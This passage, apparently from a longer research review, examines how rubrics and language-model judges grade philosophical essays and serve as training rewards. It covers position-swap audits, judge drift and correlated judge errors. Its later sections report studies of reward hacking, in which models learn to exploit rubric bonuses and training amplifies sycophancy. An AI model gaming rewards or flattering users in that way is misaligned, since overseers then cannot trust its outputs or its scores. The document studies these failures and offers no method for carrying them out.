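The totals count a human item once for each model, out of 11, that missed it, and models tend to write longer rubrics, so the percentages are more informative than the raw counts. Models added more items about duties than humans did, but such items made up a smaller share of the models' additions than of the humans'. GPT-5.4 mini sorted the items into types, and another labeller might have sorted them differently.

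The most interesting differences for a philosophical audit are in two narrower types of item. Items on presenting the dilemma in a balanced way appeared only in the model rubrics 597 times and only in the human ones 103 times. For items on separating fact from assumption, the counts were 371 and 55. The second type is hard to object to, but the first resembles R4, on which an absolutist could lose marks. A developer who replaced a human rubric with a model-written one might therefore put less weight on consequences and more on balance. The table doesn't cover the 5,043 rewritten items, so we can't tell from it whether rewriting had the same effect.

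### Whether the rewrites only made the items easier

Zhu and Lazar take the rise in scores as evidence that the old items were too narrow and held models back. A sceptic could reply that the models replaced specific requirements with vague ones that almost any response meets.

Three results support the sceptic. First, the rewritten items became easier than the items that had never broken the rule, scoring about 96 compared with 87. If rewriting had only removed excessive narrowness, one would expect the two groups to score closer together. Second, small models did nearly as well as large ones. Gemma 3 4B met 4,013 of the 4,581 rewritten items with positive weights, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4, which met 3,956. Third, the gap between the best and worst of the 13 models narrowed from 11.7 points to 7.6, so the new items separate models less well.

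It seems unfair to require every good response to mention the precedent set by ignoring a therapist. But the rewrite, which was meant to make the item more general, also replaced the value it named. The subject changed from one possible consequence to professional advice and the patient's own reasons, so a response could meet the new item without addressing what the old one was designed to detect.

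Zhu and Lazar have some evidence that the original problem was real. Three models from different developers checked items from 15 sources against the generality rule, and the human-written items had the lowest pass rate with all three. On average, 60% of the human-written items passed, compared with 81% of the model-written ones. But only 24% of the human-written items failed all three models' checks, so the figure of 44% depends on using the strictest model for the first check. Language models may also classify an item as general when it resembles what language models usually write.

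The size of the rise can't settle the dispute. Most good responses will, by definition, meet an item that reflects what most good responses include, so successful rewriting should raise scores. A more useful test would apply both versions to responses that deliberately leave out the important consideration. If those responses earned marks under the new items, the rewriting would have lowered the standard. Philosophers could also judge which version of each item a good response ought to meet, without knowing who wrote each version. The study also lacks placebo edits. Asking the same two models to reword items without changing their meaning would show how much of the rise comes from model-written phrasing alone.

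Under either reading, Zhu and Lazar did not measure a position gap, because they scored models' open-ended responses rather than matched essays arguing for opposite conclusions. Their check also did not cover neutrality between moral theories.

### Searching automatically for edits to try

An auditor's list of edits depends on which commitments she already suspects, and an automated search might suggest others. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for biases in a model judge by editing the answers the judge compares rather than the rubric.

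The system starts with pairs of answers in which one is better, and a list of seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A second model, the teacher, rewrites the worse answer to display one of these biases while trying to keep it worse. When the judge picks the rewritten answer, the system prompts the judge for a more detailed explanation of its choice. The teacher reads the explanations, identifies any biases in them and merges duplicates. The system then tests each new bias on 620 pairs from another dataset, where one answer is objectively correct, and keeps the bias if the judge's error rate rises at all. It repeats the process up to four times.

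Lai and colleagues found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small judges. The rewritten answers raised the error rate by 6.9 percentage points on average.

Accepting any increase is a low standard. For Qwen3-8B, the system accepted "moral licensing" when the error rate rose from 36.7% to 37.1%, a difference of two or three pairs. Even on unedited pairs, the error rate varied between 36.6% and 37.1% across rounds. Reber and colleagues found that rewriting can also affect a judge in ways unrelated to the intended bias. To check whether length was responsible, Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers to about their original length. In that test, which used two judges and a different dataset, most of the increase disappeared, and about 2 points remained. They did not include placebo rewrites with no bias added.

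Some of the biases on their list are philosophical commitments. One judge showed "speciesism" when it treated a pufferfish as unsuited to public office. The list defines speciesism as a form of discrimination that gives individuals different moral worth because of their species. Philosophers disagree about whether species membership matters morally, so an auditor who treated every entry on such a list as an error would be taking a side.

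The method needs three changes to produce item edits for a philosophy rubric. The auditor would collect the judge's reasons for giving one side lower marks, and have another model identify the assumption behind each reason and the rubric item it relates to. She would test the resulting edits by their effect on the position gap, because an error rate requires correct answers and a disputed question has none. She would keep an edit only if it changed the gap more than the placebos did, after correcting for the number of edits she tried.

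Lai and colleagues searched for biases on one dataset and tested them on another. The auditor should likewise use new essays for the final test, or she may keep an edit that happened to suit the first set. The search may also miss commitments that the judge and the second model share. The judge's explanations of low marks will not reveal assumptions it leaves unstated, so objections from philosophers who disagree remain a valuable source of edits.

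## What these audits miss

A rubric can pass every test described so far and still score some good work too low. An audit can also flag a rubric that is working as it should.

### Essays that reject the question

Suppose essays A and B both get 17 out of 24 on the doctor rubric, so the position gap is zero. Essay C declines to say whether a doctor may lie. It is written from care ethics, which starts from particular relationships and what the people in them need from each other. It argues that the question imagines two strangers exchanging a fact, when the real problem is how a doctor stays with someone who is hearing bad news. It supports this with one patient's story and local families' customs for handling a death. The marks below are invented.

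| Item | A | B | C | Why C gets a low mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Clear thesis | 4 | 4 | 1 | She does not answer yes or no |
| R2 Weighs harms and benefits | 1 | 4 | 2 | She describes the people affected but weighs nothing |
| R3 Strongest objection | 4 | 3 | 1 | The judge looks for objections to a yes or a no |
| R4 Balanced conclusion | 2 | 2 | 1 | She sides with neither answer |
| R5 Evidence | 2 | 3 | 1 | The judge discounts a single story and local custom |
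| R6 Intuitions about cases | 4 | 1 | 1 | She has no principle to test |
| Total | 17 | 17 | 7 | |

The auditor could add a column for care ethics to her school matrix, but an author who argues from a religious tradition might do just as badly, and she could keep adding columns indefinitely. A more general remedy is to borrow the separate paths that German law examiners use. An author who argues that the question is badly posed would earn marks for that argument in place of R2, R4 and R6, while one who merely ignored the question would earn nothing this way. Care ethicists would still have to read essay C, since it may be a weak essay that deserves its 7.

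The nearest measurement is *Polistemics* (2026), which tests language models as sources of information about politics and elections and compares how well they treat several parties instead of two. In the baseline condition, scores for the German parties ranged only from 94% to 99%. The gaps grew when the models had to work with imperfect information, and in one condition Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its scores for the others. A test that compared only the two largest parties would have missed this. The party gaps came mainly from criteria for faithfulness and for expressing the right degree of certainty, and the impartiality criteria contributed little, so an audit of only the items that mention fairness would have missed most of the difference.

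### Assumptions about method and genre

Rival schools share some assumptions. If a Kantian and a utilitarian both write in numbered premises, keep a measured tone, and test their claims against imagined cases, a rubric that requires all of this will show no gap between their scores. Matching the essays makes such requirements harder to notice because it removes the differences that would reveal them.

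A rubric item that rewards explicit premises could penalize plenty of respected philosophy, whatever its conclusions. Several of Plato's dialogues end without an answer, Nietzsche wrote aphorisms and polemics, and many medieval philosophers worked by commenting on older texts.

An auditor can test for this by changing an essay's form while keeping its position. She rewrites essay A as a dialogue, or restores the anger that its author edited out, and has the judge grade both versions. Nobody seems to have published such a test on philosophical essays. The result would need careful interpretation, because a dialogue can make an argument harder to follow, and a fair grader might mark it down for that.

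Explicit premises let readers check an argument, which is a good reason to want them whatever one's philosophical school. A course that teaches students to state their premises can reasonably grade them on it. The developer of a general-purpose model has a weaker justification for grading this way, because the rubric may lead the model to learn that philosophy comes in only one form.

### Whether equal grades are right

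A score gap in a position-swap test is a warning sign, but it can also arise because one side has better arguments. Until 1963 many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief. Edmund Gettier then published two counterexamples, and most of the field came to accept that the definition was wrong. A judge in 1965 who gave equal marks to essays for and against the definition would have ignored Gettier's counterexamples, the best argument available.

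People who want equal grades on contested questions reply that a grader should not settle them, because it may be wrong and its mistake will spread if thousands of people rely on it. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) makes this view measurable for politics by defining a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of. In its large American survey, balanced answers lowered approval by less than 10% compared with answers designed for one side, even on very divisive issues. Average approval from each side rarely exceeded 0.70, though, so balanced answers did not satisfy everyone.

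Readers' approval is a poor standard for essays. Readers can approve of an argument because it flatters them, and Gettier's paper would have been just as correct if defenders of the old definition of knowledge had disliked it. People who want graders to track the truth add that disagreement among experts does not show that the arguments are equally good. If graders had to equalise marks whenever experts disagreed, a new argument could never earn its side higher marks until the dispute was over.

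Much of this dispute is about what it means to match two essays. If the auditor has matched them for the strength of their reasons, they deserve equal grades by definition, but to do this she needs to know how strong the reasons are, which is what the two schools disagree about. If she has matched only length, structure and style, a gap in their grades may reflect a real difference in the arguments.

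Both camps can still object to some gaps. When R2 penalises a Kantian for omitting a calculation, it penalises her for rejecting a premise without considering her reasons. Even someone convinced that utilitarianism is true should want the judge to assess those reasons. So the auditor should ask how a gap arises before deciding it is an error. The gap may be fair if specialists on both sides, reading without the rubric, agree that one set of essays is less well argued, but it is much harder to defend if it disappears when the auditor rewords R2.

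The auditor also has to decide which questions count as contested. A public poll can make a settled question look open, as it might with vaccine safety. A poll of experts depends on whom the pollster counts as an expert, and philosophers of religion may divide over God's existence differently from philosophers in general. The No-Consensus Benchmark's limit of 70% support for either answer is a convenient rule, but a question with 71% support for one answer is hardly settled. The auditor can at least state her rule before grading and report whether the verdict changes under a stricter one.

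### Who picks the test cases

The auditor's own philosophy can affect the result before the judge sees an essay. Suppose a rubric favours utilitarian essays by 2 points on questions about public health and Kantian essays by 2 points on questions about promises. With ten questions of each kind, the average gap is zero. With 16 on public health and four on promises, it is

(16 × 2 − 4 × 2) ÷ 20 = 1.2 points

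in favour of the utilitarians, and reversing the mix reverses the sign. An auditor who finds public health more interesting could produce the first result in complete good faith. Her choice of opponent matters too. If her only Kantian is an absolutist, R2 looks worse than it would with a Kantian who allows exceptions.

A popular test can also pass its author's choices on to other people's models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model more politically even-handed. The training data included 3,240 new prompt pairs covering the same 60 categories and nine task types as Anthropic's test of political even-handedness, and the researchers then measured the result with Anthropic's method. The model did not train on the test itself, but a subject that Anthropic left out would be missing from both the training and the measurement.

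The auditor can limit her influence by asking each school to nominate the same number of questions and choose who writes its essays. She can then report the gap separately for each school's questions. She still decides which schools to invite, so she should publish a list of the schools she invited and those she considered but left out.

### How long an audit stays valid

A developer may replace a model judge soon after an audit. The best evidence on how this affects grades is Sunkavalli's study of 12 model judges. He pre-registered his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. The table shows how the average grade for the same Portuguese essays changed from an older model to a newer one.

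| Change of judge | Change in average grade, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain, and they went in both directions, even within the Sonnet series. Common quality checks such as correlation with human grades can miss differences in severity, because correlation doesn't measure whether a judge is harsh or lenient. All 12 judges had similar correlations with human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56. On English essays, two trained human graders differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the models were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

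Two of Sunkavalli's predictions did not hold up. He expected a new version to change its severity while agreeing with human graders as well as before, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five cases. He also expected the models to show a stronger halo effect than trained humans. His first comparison narrowly supported this, but the models and humans had graded different essays. On the same essays, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more halo-prone of the two human graders, and he regards the question as open.

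These were changes between named versions, which a careful user could notice. A hosting service can also change the model behind a name without telling anyone. To catch that, Sunkavalli had every judge grade 12 fixed essays at three points in the study. He instead found through these checks that the hosting service had withdrawn his access to Claude Sonnet 4 before he reached the English essays, so he could not finish testing it. An auditor who lost access this way could not repeat her audit if someone challenged it.

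An audit no longer applies once the model or the prompt changes. Sunkavalli did not measure position gaps, so nobody knows how often an update changes one. The gap would stay the same if the judge's severity changed equally on both sides. But a judge's severity need not be uniform, since on two of the four English essay sets the judges were harsher on strong essays than on weak ones.

Regrading a fixed set of essays after each update is an easy safeguard. With 20 essays, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the fifth, a 19-point change, needed about 100 essays. In his data, the effect of an update varied between essays with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points. If it varies independently for the two essays in a pair, the change in their gap has a standard deviation √2 times as large. Detecting a 1-point change (out of 24) in the average position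 gap, with the usual 80% power, would then take roughly 20 to 98 pairs.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Repeating an audit with several judges helps less if they share the same blind spots. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this effect in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, using pairs of chatbot answers where one answer was known to be better. Judges with correlated errors count as a smaller number of independent judges, just as several pairs of essays on one question count as a smaller number of independent pairs. The same formula gives the number in both cases. The results below come from the same 400 pairs of answers.

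| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Six frontier and five small models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The three frontier models come from different companies, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. An auditor who used all three would have little more evidence than if she used only one. Adding small models made the panel's errors more independent, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models.

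Kohli (2026) got a similar result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that nine independent judges of the same accuracy would achieve.

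Model judges also tend to make the same errors when they grade with rubrics. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary model judges with two classifiers that return probabilities and write no reasoning, on material that included essays by language learners. The ordinary judges repeated 96.0% of one classifier's most confident errors and 86.5% of the other's. If the errors were independent, they would have matched about half the time. On all seven datasets with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human graders.

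Errors that the judge shares with an essay's writer can also affect the essay's score. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they mark a wrong answer as correct when they would have made the same mistake. The effect was largest for models from the judge's own provider. An auditor who needs model-written essays should therefore get them from another provider.

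All these studies compare judges with an accepted answer, which a contested philosophical question does not have. If every judge prefers essay B, there is no label to show that they are wrong. Models that share factual errors probably also share philosophical leanings, but that is only an inference. The auditor can reduce the risk by adding human graders from opposing schools. She should also keep the cases where judges disagree. Liu and colleagues discard such cases in training, and they warn that this could remove cases where only one judge is right. In a philosophy audit, that judge might be the only one that read "evidence" in R5 broadly enough to include a Kantian's reasons.

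### Small gaps and training

A gap in grades too small to matter much to one student can have a large effect when the grade is a training reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed how this happens for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. Training of this kind makes high-scoring answers more likely while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, it multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(β × reward), where β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

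The same mathematics applies to positions. Suppose a model defends lying in half its answers about the doctor, and those answers earn slightly more on average but otherwise have the same spread of scores. Its odds of defending the lie after training are

new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap)

A gap of half a point out of 24 is about 0.021 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. An auditor with a 1-point threshold would dismiss it, and detecting it reliably would take hundreds of pairs. If β is 10, the gap raises the share of answers that defend the lie from 50% to 55%. The share rises to 74% if β is 50 and to 89% if β is 100. A model that started with a firm view would change less. If only 2% of its answers defended the lie, a β of 50 would raise that share to about 5%.

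These percentages were calculated for an invented case. In experiments on sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement and that the model's behaviour drifted in every set-up they considered. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism for human graders, in which random differences between graders average out but a bias they share carries over into the trained model. This proposal is also an argument about how training works.

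The closest evidence again concerns political leanings, not philosophical ones. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the published constitution for Claude into a rubric of 329 items and used 89 of them, separately weighted, as a reward. They raised the weight on conservative argument and lowered the weight on liberal argument by the same amount. Three models trained on the highest-scoring answers became more conservative, even on political topics left out of the training. If philosophical leanings spread the same way, a tilt in a rubric about doctors could affect what a model writes about promises. But these changes were deliberate and large enough to cover roughly the range of political leanings among existing models, so they do not show what a barely detectable gap would do.

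Models do not learn to exploit every bias during training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a secret bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as praising its own answer. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight set-ups, after 68 to 478 training steps, and did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the other two it never did, perhaps because the feature was too rare for the model to produce by chance. Taking a side on a moral question is common and easy, so a model should find that kind of bonus easily. However, the bonuses in the experiment were far larger than half a point out of 24.

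A better judge helps with only some of these problems. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tracked the rubric items in medicine and science that a model began to satisfy, according to the judge used to train it. When that judge was weak, the share of these gains that three stronger judges unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When it was strong, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. Yet even after training with the strong judge, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The rubric rewarded completeness but didn't cover some faults, so applying it more accurately could not fix them.

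Developers may also tune a judge until it passes the audit. A judge tuned on 71 known pairs might learn to give equal marks whenever an essay mentions doctors and lying, but still favour one side on promises. No study here measures this failure in a judge, but it is a common risk when fitting any system to a small set of examples. The auditor can reduce the risk by keeping some questions secret and commissioning new pairs after the tuning. She should also test the trained model itself by asking it open questions before and after training and counting how often it takes each side.

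*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some rubric items at each training step, so that a model cannot earn reward by following a fixed template. This would not remove a philosophical tilt. If all items have equal weight and the same chance of being left out, the score gap between the swapped positions, averaged over many steps, equals the gap on the full rubric.

### Declaring the commitments

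If a rubric cannot be neutral, its author can at least say where it stands. A statement for the doctor rubric might read:

"This rubric assumes that harms and benefits are relevant to every moral question and that intuitions about cases are evidence. It suits a course that teaches those methods. Absolutists about duty, particularists and care ethicists may lose marks for reasons they reject. The rubric is unsuitable for comparing schools of thought or training a general-purpose model."

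The author would add the judge's exact version, the date of the audit, the questions used and the smallest gap the audit could detect.

Separate items and weights make this kind of statement easier to write. When Gaebler and colleagues estimated weights from one model's own rankings of answers, the resulting reward favoured sycophancy, although the constitution behind the rankings discourages it. They could see the mistake because sycophancy had its own item, and they corrected it by changing that item's weight. A single overall grade would have hidden the mistake. They also point out that making weights visible does not settle whose values a model should follow.

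A rubric's author can disclose only the commitments she knows about, and a student who must take the course gains little from learning that its rubric works against her. The users of a trained model will probably never see the rubric. Restricting how a rubric is used therefore matters more than disclosing its commitments. A teacher can use the doctor rubric as it stands if her students know what it assumes and can appeal to a human examiner. A developer who wants a training reward for open moral questions should leave out R2, R4 and R6, or reword them until adherents of the main schools accept them. The developer should then check which positions the trained model takes.
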